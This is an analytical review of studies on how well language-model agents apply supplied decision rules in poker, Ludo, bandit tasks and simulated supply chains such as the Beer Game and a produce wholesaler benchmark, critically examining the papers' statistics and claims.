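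Wang tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner for 200 hands each. Four copies of the same model played against each other, each with a different prompt. The baseline prompt was to make profitable decisions and reply with an action only. Another was to think step by step about the hand, the pot odds and the opponents. A third was to play in a "tight-aggressive" style, which means playing few hands but betting strongly on them. The last supplied the rule: estimate equity and pot odds mentally, fold if equity is lower, and call or raise if it is higher.

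For comparison, Wang's software estimated equity from 500 simulated deals. Its reference action was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, call if the two were within 5 percentage points, and raise otherwise. The table shows how often each model took the reference action, with the number of decisions in brackets.

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
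| Baseline | 53.1% (343) | 55.9% (558) | 54.7% (406) |
| Step by step | 61.0% (387) | 56.9% (441) | 54.4% (419) |
| Tight-aggressive | 55.5% (265) | 60.4% (386) | 58.3% (254) |
| Betting rule | 54.6% (388) | 49.3% (499) | 59.9% (387) |

Compared with the baseline, the rule changed adherence by +1.5 points for Haiku, −6.6 for Flash-Lite and +5.2 for DeepSeek. Only Flash-Lite's drop is statistically significant (p is about 0.03), and that calculation wrongly treats decisions within a hand as independent. Wang reports that Haiku's adherence differed significantly among the four prompts (p = 0.04), but the published percentages and counts give a p-value of about 0.14.

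Wang concludes that putting the rule in the prompt doesn't reliably make agents follow it more often. The table can't fully support this because the supplied rule and the reference differ. With 42% equity in the hand above, an agent could obey its prompt by calling, but only a raise would match the reference. The mismatch may be worst when a player can stay in for free, because the pot odds are then zero and the reference, applied literally, requires a bet with almost any hand.

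The rule prompt also required a reply with the action alone, so Haiku and Flash-Lite couldn't write out their reasoning, while DeepSeek-Reasoner still thought before it answered. DeepSeek was the only model whose highest score came with the rule, though its four scores didn't differ significantly. Perhaps a model has to think to benefit from a numerical rule, but the three models differ in many other ways. Wang scored decisions rather than winnings, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift in the usual sense.

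### Estimate, rule and action

A separate diagnostic prompt is more informative. It required the agent to write its equity, pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines before acting. This time the rule matched the reference, including the 5-point margin for raising. Wang could then check whether the equity estimate was accurate, whether the decision followed from the agent's own numbers, and whether the action matched the decision.

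Haiku took the reference action in 62.1% of 1,928 readable decisions, compared with 54.6% with the silent rule and 61.0% with the step-by-step prompt, which contained no rule. Writing out the reasoning may therefore have helped Haiku more than the rule did, though the comparison is rough because the runs were separate.

The models rarely acted against their stated decisions. Haiku did so 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek 1.4%. These rates depended heavily on how Wang extracted the decision. A program that searched Haiku's free text for phrases such as "should raise" gave a contradiction rate of 26.4%, largely because Haiku had mentioned several options before choosing one.

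Most of the trouble came earlier. Wang sorted the errors that had all four lines by their apparent cause.

| Cause of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 15 points | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied to the agent's own numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one misapplication, Haiku estimated its equity at 42% and its pot odds at 16.7%, restated the rule correctly, and then called, saying the hand had only "marginal strength". Under the rule, it should have raised based on those estimates.

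Nearly all of Haiku's misapplications of the rule (99.5%) were too cautious. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions. But the asymmetry is partly built in, because raising is the boldest action available and any departure from a prescribed raise is therefore more cautious. A fairer test would compare how often Haiku broke the rule when the rule prescribed a raise and when it prescribed a fold. The size of the misses is better evidence for Wang's view. Haiku's stated equity averaged 19 points above the threshold for raising, too wide a gap to miss through careless arithmetic.

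### Unwilling or unable

Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, even when the hand looked weak. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and adherence rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently do the comparison in many of the cases it had been getting wrong, but it had been giving its own judgement of the hand more weight than the rule.

DeepSeek rarely overrode the rule, and its errors came mostly from its estimates. Yet the two models made these three kinds of error at similar rates, in 34% of readable decisions for Haiku and 37% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure covers only 62% of its decisions because it often stopped before giving the labelled answer. A single adherence score would make the models look alike, even though firmer wording might help Haiku and a calculator would be more useful to DeepSeek.

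Some of DeepSeek's apparent estimation errors may also reflect sound judgement. In about four-fifths of its larger errors, its equity estimate was too low. If the simulation dealt opponents random cards, as simple equity calculators do, it would overstate a player's chances against someone who has just bet heavily. A model that took the bet into account would then appear to underestimate equity.

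Models also make simpler mistakes, such as misreading their cards. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had models play 5,000 hands each against a superhuman poker program. GPT-5.3, the best of them, misread about 2% of its own hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. A model that misreads its hand would get its equity wrong even if it followed the betting rule.

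Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tried an elaborate version of the calculator remedy. Their software classifies the hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, retrieves the relevant expert advice, and narrows the model's choice to a few reasonable actions. The table gives results against the same superhuman program, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand, with one standard error.

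| Player | Unaided | With PokerSkill | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 | 49% |
| The software with no language model | – | −132 ± 19 | – |

A model can do little better than break even against a near-perfect opponent, so the amount it loses without the rule is roughly its headroom. With the rule, all three models recovered about half of that loss or slightly more, which fits the headroom hypothesis, although Opus 4.7's gain is within the margin of error.

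When the software played alone, always taking the first action on its list, it did as well as GPT-5.5 did unaided. Only GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill clearly beat the software alone, so much of the Claude models' improvement could have come from the software's choices. PokerSkill also combines calculated facts, advisory rules and enforced limits, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Size and consistency

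*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported a "knowing-doing gap" in poker. In one example, the small model Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 samples of each model's reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. In a simplified form of poker, the score for factual accuracy rose from 0.18 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 1.23 for the 72-billion-parameter version, while the score for acting consistently with the reasoning rose only from 1.53 to 1.78.

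The sample is small, and the grader was a language model. Still, the models compared all belong to one family, and the comparison suggests that size improves the estimates an agent uses in a rule more than its consistency in acting on them, which was already fairly high.

### Legal moves and good moves in Ludo

Obeying a game's rules is also weak evidence about how a model chooses among legal moves. *LudoBench* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) gave six models 480 positions from Ludo, a dice game in which each player races four pieces around a board. The prompt explained the rules but didn't list the legal moves.

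DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku each chose an illegal move less than 1% of the time, but they usually made opposite choices in two situations. After rolling a six, DeepSeek brought a new piece into play 88% of the time, while Haiku advanced one already on the board 95% of the time. When they could either capture an opponent's piece or bring one of their own home, DeepSeek always captured, while Haiku brought its piece home 88% of the time. A search program that looks a few moves ahead always brought out the new piece in the first situation and always brought its piece home in the second, so DeepSeek mostly matched it in the first and Haiku in the second.

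Each of the six models chose the same piece as the search program in only 40% to 46% of positions. The program is an imperfect standard, since it won just 59% of games against a simple scoring formula, but the contrast between DeepSeek and Haiku doesn't depend on it. Similarly, two purchasing agents could both stay within a spending cap every week while one bought too little and the other bought stock nobody wanted.

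Jain and Kumar also tried looser rules, such as telling a model to play safely. These had weak effects and sometimes backfired. With that instruction, Haiku captured more often when the alternative was a safe square (88%, up from 66%). The model has to decide for itself what counts as safe, so it is hard to tell whether Haiku ignored the instruction or misunderstood it.

### Failing to use a correct answer

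A model may correctly calculate what a rule prescribes and then do something else, much as agents in business simulations write diagnoses that they don't act on. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 27B, an older open model, to choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average payoffs. They prompted it to use a standard rule that adds a bonus to each button's average payoff so far and picks the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons the model has tried less.

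The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations but pressed it only about a fifth of the time. It usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Reinforcement learning made smaller Gemma models explore more, and training on examples of the rule in use brought a small model's performance close to the rule's. This supports the idea that training can teach a model a rule, though the researchers did not train the 27-billion-parameter model where they measured the gap between identifying the right button and pressing it.

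*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for the same kind of failure when no one supplies a rule. In the simplest game, a model and its opponent each choose A or B, and the model can infer the opponent's habits from earlier rounds. The researchers trained a simple formula called a linear probe to estimate those habits from the numbers inside the network. In most of their tests, the probe's estimate was more accurate than the one the model gave when asked.

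Choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of these games for the three open models tested. That count includes games with tiny gains, so a better measure of the scale is that Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play. The models also failed to make the best use of the estimates they stated themselves, which matters because a probe might extract information that a model cannot use.

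Part of the cause was a bias towards the letter A. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. Putting the probe's estimate in the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs, so giving a model a correct input may not be enough.

The problem is smaller in newer models but grows as the game gets harder. Without a reasoning scratchpad, GPT-5.4 mini could have done better by acting on its own stated estimate in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

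Sobotka and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3, and versions from before and after instruction training where these were available. The largest model's estimates were the most accurate on average, but the 14-billion-parameter model did not consistently beat the 8-billion one. The probe's estimate was usually better than the stated one both before and after instruction training, so the training was probably not the main cause of the difference. These comparisons cover only how models form and report estimates, not whether size or training changes how well they act on them.

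## Supply-chain agents with a budget cap

In the poker experiments, an agent could misapply or ignore its betting rule. Long and colleagues prevented this by having software enforce a spending limit on agents that ran a simulated supply chain. They tried the same kind of limit on models of very different ability, so we can compare how much each model gained from it. The weakest did much worse than student teams on average, while the strongest beat all but one of them.

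### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Each week, every player decides only how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain or, for the factory, how many to produce. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players cannot talk to one another. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer arrives two weeks after the supplier ships it. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but can't yet deliver costs $1. The players aim to minimize the total cost for the whole chain.

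In the standard game, customers want 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. This change can cause large swings in orders. Suppose every player tries to have three weeks' worth of sales in stock or on the way, and expects future orders to match the latest one. When sales rise from 4 to 8, the retailer has to replace the 8 cases it sold and raise its target from 12 to 24, so it orders 20. The wholesaler now expects orders of 20 a week and orders 68. By the same arithmetic, the distributor orders 260 and the factory starts making 1,028. When the retailer goes back to ordering 8, the wholesaler has far too much beer coming and orders nothing.

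This growth in the swings is called the bullwhip effect. Most people react less sharply than the players in this example, but many forget about beer they have already ordered and order more to cover the same shortage, which prolongs the swings.

### Changing the model

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to copies of one model. The table shows the average total cost, in dollars, of a 20-week game for each model and kind of help. Student teams averaged $3,207.

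| Model | No help | Budget cap | Customer demand shared | Cap and shared demand | Reworded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7,093 | – | – | – | 4,734 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | – | 3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 | 1,758 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 | 1,236 |

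Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%. Long and colleagues class the first three models in the table as non-reasoning and the last three as reasoning, and conclude that reasoning ability matters more than any kind of help. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article on the same experiments, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues add that the newer models often used an order-up-to policy, restocking to a fixed target each week, and that the older ones often couldn't explain their orders coherently. If so, the stronger models already had a sound ordering rule, which would be a good reason for them to need less help.

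However, the comparisons don't show that reasoning made the difference. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, like gpt-4o and gpt-5, differ in more than thinking. Llama 4 Maverick may not belong in the reasoning group, because Meta released it as a general instruction-trained model, not as one trained to think at length before answering. It is also larger than Llama 3.3 70B, although the paper describes it as smaller. It has about 400 billion parameters, and the "17B" in its full name counts only those it uses for each token. Maverick is a mixture of experts and Llama 3.3 70B is dense, so the 82% drop in cost came with changes in network architecture, total size and training, and perhaps with no change in thinking.

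It is also unclear which model did best in the 20-week games. The paper's results table lists it as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an ordinary instruction-trained model, but groups it with the reasoning models. The text names Qwen-3 4B, which can generate reasoning before answering. In 25-week games, Qwen-3 4B averaged $1,585, compared with $3,927 for GPT-5 mini and $4,026 for Llama 4 Maverick. Whichever model played the 20-week games, a very small model did best at both lengths, so size doesn't explain the ranking either.

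DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a reasoning model, but Long and colleagues report that it and Microsoft's Phi-4 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. The earlier article describes the same failures as answers in the wrong format, which would make them weaker evidence of poor judgement about stock. The prompt may have contributed, because it required agents to start their reply with the order in a fixed format and add nothing after it, but then gave an example of how the reply should end. A model that writes out its reasoning first could easily break the initial instruction while following the example.

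### How the cap stops a panic order

The cap limits each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. Customers want 184 cases over the 25 weeks of the standard game, so if we count each case as $1, an agent can order up to 368. An agent that orders 4 cases a week for the first four weeks has 352 left. In the example above, the cap would reduce the factory's order from 1,028 cases to at most 352. It would allow the distributor's order for 260 but leave the distributor only 92 cases for the rest of the game. This kind of cap therefore does little to limit a moderate first panic order, but it greatly limits a second one. Since each company reacts to the orders it receives, stopping one large order also prevents a larger one further up the chain.

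The agents may have known about the cap, since the published prompt has a slot for budget information next to the stock figures. An agent that saw its money running out might have ordered less without the software having to enforce the cap. If so, the cap worked partly as advice. *MANGO Arena* (2026), another simulated supply chain run by language models, logs every attempt to break a rule. Such a log would help separate the effect of advice from that of enforcement.

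The cap also depended on knowing how much beer customers would want over the whole game, which the agents had to work out as they played. Some of the benefit therefore came from the designers' advance knowledge. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a real firm would find the cap harder to set, because a loose one gives little protection and a tight one stops an agent from responding to a genuine rise in demand.

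### Gains for weaker and stronger models

The cap reduced average costs for every model that Long and colleagues tested it on. The table below shows the reduction in the 20-week game and the standard deviation across 30 runs as a percentage of the average cost. The last column divides the saving by the headroom, which is the difference between the model's average cost without the cap and $652. That figure is the lowest average in the experiment and stands in for the true minimum, which is unknown.

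| Model | Saving | Spread without cap | Spread with cap | Saving ÷ headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $2,742 (39%) | 13% | 6% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | $534 (25%) | 42% | 39% | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $845 (41%) | 46% | 37% | 0.59 |
| Small Qwen model | $20 (3%) | – | – | 0.26 |

In dollars, the weakest model gained by far the most and the strongest gained almost nothing, but much of that difference arises because weaker models had more avoidable cost to cut. As a share of avoidable cost, Llama 4 Maverick gained more than GPT-4o mini, even though Llama played much better. The Qwen ratio is fragile because Qwen had only $76 of avoidable cost, so a slightly lower minimum cost would shrink the ratio a lot. The same change would make little difference for the other three models.

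If the 30 runs are independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the saving from the cap are roughly 36% to 42% for GPT-4o mini, 8% to 39% for GPT-5 mini and 27% to 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. The cap clearly helped all three, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models by how much they depended on it. The cap also didn't make up for a weak model, since GPT-4o mini with the cap still incurred twice the costs of GPT-5 mini without it.

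Long and colleagues see the cap mainly as insurance against rare, costly mistakes. The best evidence for this view comes from Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game, where the cap reduced the average cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%. In the shorter game, the cap saved 3%. If that result is also for Qwen-3 4B, it suggests that the cap mattered mostly when there was time for orders to escalate. The insurance explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o mini, whose costs were high in every run and varied little. For that model, the cap seems to have corrected routine over-ordering.

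### Shared data and a reworded goal

In another condition, an "orchestrator" that could see the whole chain told every agent what customers wanted that week but made no decisions. Costs fell by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for the small Qwen model. Shared demand is extra information rather than a supplied rule, but it addresses the same problem as the cap, because a wholesaler that knows customers want 8 cases is less likely to treat an order for 20 as real demand. For GPT-5 mini, the savings from the two overlapped almost completely, since the cap alone brought its average cost to $1,608 and adding shared demand reduced it by only another $12.

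Five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini far more than the cap did. Its costs fell by 69% to $2,171, close to what GPT-5 mini achieved with no help. This suggests that a poor understanding of demand contributed more to GPT-4o mini's costs than unrestrained spending did. Long and colleagues report that the more advanced models did worse with the history and analysis than with the current week's demand alone.

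They also reworded the agents' goal. Instead of minimising total costs, the agents were to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". This is the only form of help in the experiment that consisted purely of words about how to decide, so it comes closest to an advisory rule. It reduced costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. (Those two models have exactly the same average cost without help, $7,093, which could be a copying error.)

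With the new wording, costs fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick but rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the small Qwen model, although the text calls the effect on more advanced models negligible. Khan found a similar pattern in arithmetic, where wording that helped weaker models hindered a stronger one. The new wording stated the goal more vaguely, since it left out the weights, and the confusion could do more harm to a model that understood the game well. With the enforced cap, by contrast, none of the four models did worse on average.

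### The agent bullwhip

Averages don't show how much the agents' behaviour changed from one run to the next. Long and colleagues replayed the same game with the same customers and prompt, and measured how much each company's order for a given week varied across runs. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied slightly, the wholesaler's more, and the distributor's and factory's most. The variation also grew as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this growth in differences between runs the agent bullwhip, as distinct from the ordinary bullwhip effect, which is a growth in swings within one game.

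The differences remained when customers wanted exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand did not cause them. Each agent placed slightly different orders from run to run, and its suppliers reacted to them. Majority voting didn't help, even when the software asked the model for each order 100 times and used the most common answer. Long and colleagues infer that the model had no stable ordering policy for the vote to recover.

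Their mathematical model shows how quickly small differences can grow. Each company forecasts demand by giving the latest order a weight of λ and its previous forecast the rest, then restocks to θ times that forecast. If every company does the same, the variance of orders grows on average by at least this factor at each step up the chain:

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With a target of three weeks' sales (θ = 3) and a cautious weight of λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. With λ = 1, as in the 1,028-case order example, Γ is 25.

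Random variation in an agent's own decisions spreads in the same way. Suppose the retailer's stock target varies between runs with a standard deviation of one case. Three steps up the chain, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2 × 2.6³, or about 35, which is a standard deviation of about 6 cases. This simplified model allows negative orders and includes no budget. A budget cap would limit the growth in variance by limiting how much each company can order from its supplier.

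### Reinforcement learning in place of a cap

Long and colleagues also tried to remove the instability in Qwen-3 4B by training it. The model played batches of simulated games, and training made it more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs than the same company's decisions in the same week of the other games. Customer demand in training varied randomly around an average that changed from game to game. The test used the standard jump in demand from 4 cases to 8. These are the results for the 25-week game, over 30 runs.

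| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Spread | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Budget cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Reinforcement learning | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Training reduced the average cost by 40%, nearly twice as much as the cap did. Both reduced the variation in costs, relative to the average, by about the same amount. After training, no company ordered as many as 100 cases in any week, though nothing prevented it. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only small further gains.

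This is the paper's best evidence on what makes a model depend on a limit, because only the training changed while the network and its size stayed the same. It supports the hypothesis that training can teach a model what a rule would otherwise supply. However, the model didn't necessarily learn the rule itself. It learned to order sensibly, so its orders rarely came near the cap and the cap had little effect. This doesn't show whether the model would obey a written cap that conflicted with its own plan. Bansal and colleagues' wholesale buyer is more relevant to that question.

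A budget cap needs no training and works on a model that a firm can reach only through its maker's API, but someone has to choose a sensible limit. Training the model instead requires access to its weights, a lot of computing power and a simulation that records costs along the supply chain.

When Long and colleagues trained each company's agent separately on that company's own costs, the supply chain did worse than with the untrained model. Their other training method succeeded, which they attribute to system-wide cost information. But the version behind their main results also scored each decision by the later costs of the company that made it. Unlike the separate training, it used the experience of all four companies to update one shared model, and this pooling may explain its success.

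### The student teams and the famous game

Long and colleagues report costs up to 67% below those of student teams in their abstract, and up to 80% below in their conclusion. The first figure is for Llama 4 Maverick with the cap and shared demand, and the second matches the result for the small Qwen model with the same help. Both figures compare the agents' average cost with the average for only 11 student teams, excluding one team whose costs reached $208,920.

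Four of the 11 student teams spent more than $4,700, which pulled the students' average far above the median of $1,735. GPT-5 mini without help spent 33% less than that average, but seven teams spent less than it did. Four teams also beat $1,063, the result behind the 67% figure. The paper sometimes describes its human players as experts or trained professionals, but they were students playing a classroom game. These facts weaken the claim that unaided reasoning models manage a supply chain better than people do, though they don't affect the comparison of a model with and without the cap.

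Newer models' advantage may come partly from prior knowledge of the game. It is decades old and widely taught, and the prompt told each agent that it was playing the Beer Distribution Game. A model that read about the game in training may know that demand jumps early on and then stays flat. That knowledge wouldn't help a firm whose customers are less predictable.

### Newer agents and typhoon warnings

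Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, avoided naming the game for that reason. Their chain had a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, and ran for 40 days. The agents knew that demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 units a day. The researchers compared four much newer models, at low reasoning effort, with an order-up-to rule that software applied without a language model.

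In some runs, the agents received a warning on day 11 that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the importer's port for three days. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. For comparison, the software rule raised the importer's stock target by the expected shortage. The table shows the agents' extra orders when the chance rose to 70%, as a multiple of the rule's extra orders. It also shows the average effect of having warnings.

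| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra orders under the warning | Change in cost from warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | 1.0 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.9 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.8 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.3 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.4 | +169 |

Three of the four models ordered too much when they expected a shortage, which supports Long and colleagues' view that agents are prone to panic buying. The warnings clearly raised costs for the two Claude models, which did worse with warnings than without on all ten sequences of customer demand. The smaller increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance.

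In normal weather, however, there was no bullwhip effect to restrain. Orders from all four models swung less than customer demand at every company in the chain. Their costs were 4% to 77% higher than the rule's, mainly because they held too much stock. Terra and Opus, which thought before most replies, each did better than the other model from the same developer. But Sol, which usually didn't think first, did better than Opus, so thinking alone doesn't explain the ranking.

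Sonnet's loss came largely from giving too little weight to goods on the way, a mistake human players also make. According to Joo and colleagues, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) had already found that language models don't fully count these goods. Sonnet's importer gave them 27% of the weight it gave to stock in hand, and its wholesaler gave them 13%. People in a classic experiment gave them 34%, and the other three models gave them between 47% and 90%. During the closure, Sonnet's importer kept ordering more than usual, although nothing could arrive until the port reopened.

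Joo and colleagues didn't test a budget cap, but their figures suggest that one as loose as Long and colleagues' would have achieved little. A cap of twice the expected demand over 40 days would be 320 units for each company. The largest extra order by any company during the five days of warnings was about 16 units, on top of the usual 20 or so. These agents lost money through moderate orders that came too late or from the wrong company, and a limit on total spending would have allowed nearly all of those orders.

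## A wholesale buyer given rules and then trained

Bansal and colleagues gave their wholesale buyer written rules for buying, which the supply-chain model trained by Long and colleagues did not have. They changed the rules several times, then compared trained and untrained versions of the buyer under the same final wording. Their simulation, SMB Bench, is a harder test of judgement than the Beer Game because a bad decision may do no harm for weeks.

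### The business and the fixed rule

The model buys produce over 90 days for a wholesaler. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers that order in advance. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the model's only information about earlier days comes from its own notes and the business's records. It can compare suppliers and place orders. It can also switch on "cover" for a customer, which makes the software buy anything missing from that customer's delivery at a local market for about two and a half times the wholesale price.

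Some of the costs are hard to see. Sales records omit what shoppers would have bought if the shelf had not been empty. In a "customer-loss" quarter, restaurants that receive short deliveries order less in later weeks, and a buyer whose deliveries are 10% short for three weeks loses two-thirds of their business. In a "supplier-shock" quarter, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. Each of six businesses is run under these two conditions and a normal one, which makes 18 tasks. Sixteen models tried each task three times, and 859 of the 864 runs produced a score.

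For comparison, the researchers wrote a fixed buying rule that software applies without a language model. Every morning it does the following:

1. It estimates daily demand from the last 14 days of sales, correcting for hours when the shelf was empty.
2. It adds up the customer orders due, the expected walk-in sales until a delivery can arrive, and another 1.5 days of sales as a buffer.
3. It subtracts the stock in hand and on the way, and orders the difference from the cheapest supplier.
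4. If a customer's order is still short, it buys locally only when the local price is within 5% of the contract price.

Suppose shoppers bought 9 kg of onions on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of the 16 opening hours. The corrected estimate of demand is 18 kg. If that is a typical day's demand, delivery takes one day, restaurants have booked 30 kg and the business has 25 kg in stock or on the way, the rule gives an order of 18 × 2.5 + 30 − 25 = 50 kg. The rule stores no notes, and its method never changes.

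The table shows average profit per quarter for some of the buyers. "Changed" quarters are the customer-loss and supplier-shock ones.

| Buyer | All tasks | Normal quarters | Changed quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-foresight solver | +$16,923 | – | – |
| Scripted expert | +$10,795 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$7,749 | +$10,145 | +$6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$7,703 | +$9,346 | +$6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$7,275 | +$12,545 | +$4,640 |
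| Fixed buying rule | +$6,412 | +$10,051 | +$4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +$907 | +$9,401 | −$3,340 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Only three models in the table beat the fixed rule on average, and none did so in every run. The solver uses information about the future, so no real buyer could match it. The scripted expert is a fairer standard because it uses only information available to the models. It combines orders to save on delivery fees, covers every customer from the first day and keeps enough stock to last until the next delivery. Every model earned at least $3,000 a quarter less than the scripted expert.

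The fixed rule's advantage over most models was larger when conditions changed, even though the rule never adapts. Opus 5.5 nearly matched the rule in normal quarters but fell almost $8,000 behind when conditions changed. The rule probably does better because it buys enough produce, and a buyer that rarely delivers less than customers ordered gives them little reason to leave. All nine models that the researchers studied in detail bought 5% to 42% less produce than the rule did, and runs that bought less also earned less.

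The 16 models received the objective, the tools and the accounting rules but no buying strategy. The ranking therefore compares a rule with models that used their own judgement, and it can't show how much any model would gain from being given the rule.

### Forecasts that did not become orders

Many of the models seem to have bought too little even when their own notes indicated that they needed more stock. In 136 cases, a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand for a product. In 107 of them (79%), it then stocked less than 60% of that forecast. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned a "modest increase". Broccoli was then out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

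Stocking less than a forecast isn't always a mistake with food that spoils, and the notebooks sometimes included a reason for holding back. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested whether ordering more would have helped, using 50 cases in which Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written after a shortage that it should restock. The models had raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the orders described in the notes, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

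The gap was wider for lost customers, where the models also had to work out the cause. Short deliveries drove customers away in 323 quarters, and the models wrote that this was the cause in 69 of them. They also protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of those 69.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, found a similar gap with a different simulation, in which a model restocks an electronics importer for 26 weeks and explains each week's order in writing. Six kinds of hidden problem can occur, such as a failing supplier or a congested port. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week they began. Their orders were much weaker. The scoring scale sets 0 at a simple restocking rule that ignores every warning sign and 1 at a strong statistical policy. Claude averaged 0.49, GPT 0.62, DeepSeek −0.23 and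 Grok −0.13. DeepSeek's average understates its performance a little, since it had lower costs than the simple rule in 28 of 50 games.

These models also made the opposite error. DeepSeek correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then paid for air freight and ordered 80 units when weekly demand was about 20 and 117 units were already on the way. A rule that only made buyers bolder would have suited the produce models better than DeepSeek.

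### Changing the written rules

To study rules directly, Bansal and colleagues tested successive versions of the instructions for one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a business reserved for development. The starting prompt contained the benchmark's rules and the format for using its tools. The researchers then added a formula for estimating hidden demand and advice from experienced wholesalers. Next, they added run-safety limits on how the model works rather than what it buys, telling it to make no more than about 15 tool calls per response and to do its sums in the database.

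Finally, they added two buying rules drawn from the records of four other businesses. One was to cover every customer from the first day and rarely switch the cover off. The other, the stock cap, was to hold no more of a product than the model forecast it would sell before the date its shop price drops.

| Instructions | Runs | Completed | Average profit | Normal | Customer loss | Supplier shock |
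|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 9 | 78% | −$8,599 | +$15,778 | −$15,743 | −$25,831 |
| Formula and advice added | 12 | 58% | −$15,188 | −$4,596 | −$15,368 | −$25,600 |
| Run-safety limits added | 6 | 100% | −$967 | +$13,193 | −$4,377 | −$11,718 |
| Two buying rules added | 12 | 92% | +$1,216 | +$3,847 | +$6,239 | −$6,437 |
| Same rules, trained model | 12 | 100% | +$2,419 | +$4,734 | +$3,970 | −$1,445 |
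| Same rules with a cost exception, untrained | 12 | 100% | −$4,473 | +$2,924 | −$2,630 | −$13,713 |

These averages include failed runs, which the researchers scored at −$25,000 however well the business had been doing. Runs usually failed because the model's output exceeded its length limit. Five of the 12 runs with the advice failed. The other seven lost about $8,200 on average, compared with $3,900 for the seven completed runs under the starting prompt. So the advice may have made buying worse too, and the cost of spoiled food did double. But the two sets of completed runs may not contain the same mix of easy and hard quarters, and the overall drop of $6,589 is only 1.7 times its standard error.

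The penalty also inflates the gain from the next step. Adding the run-safety limits raised profit by about $14,200, but roughly half of that came from eliminating the penalties for failed runs. An instruction to keep responses short raised the score more than any rule about produce did.

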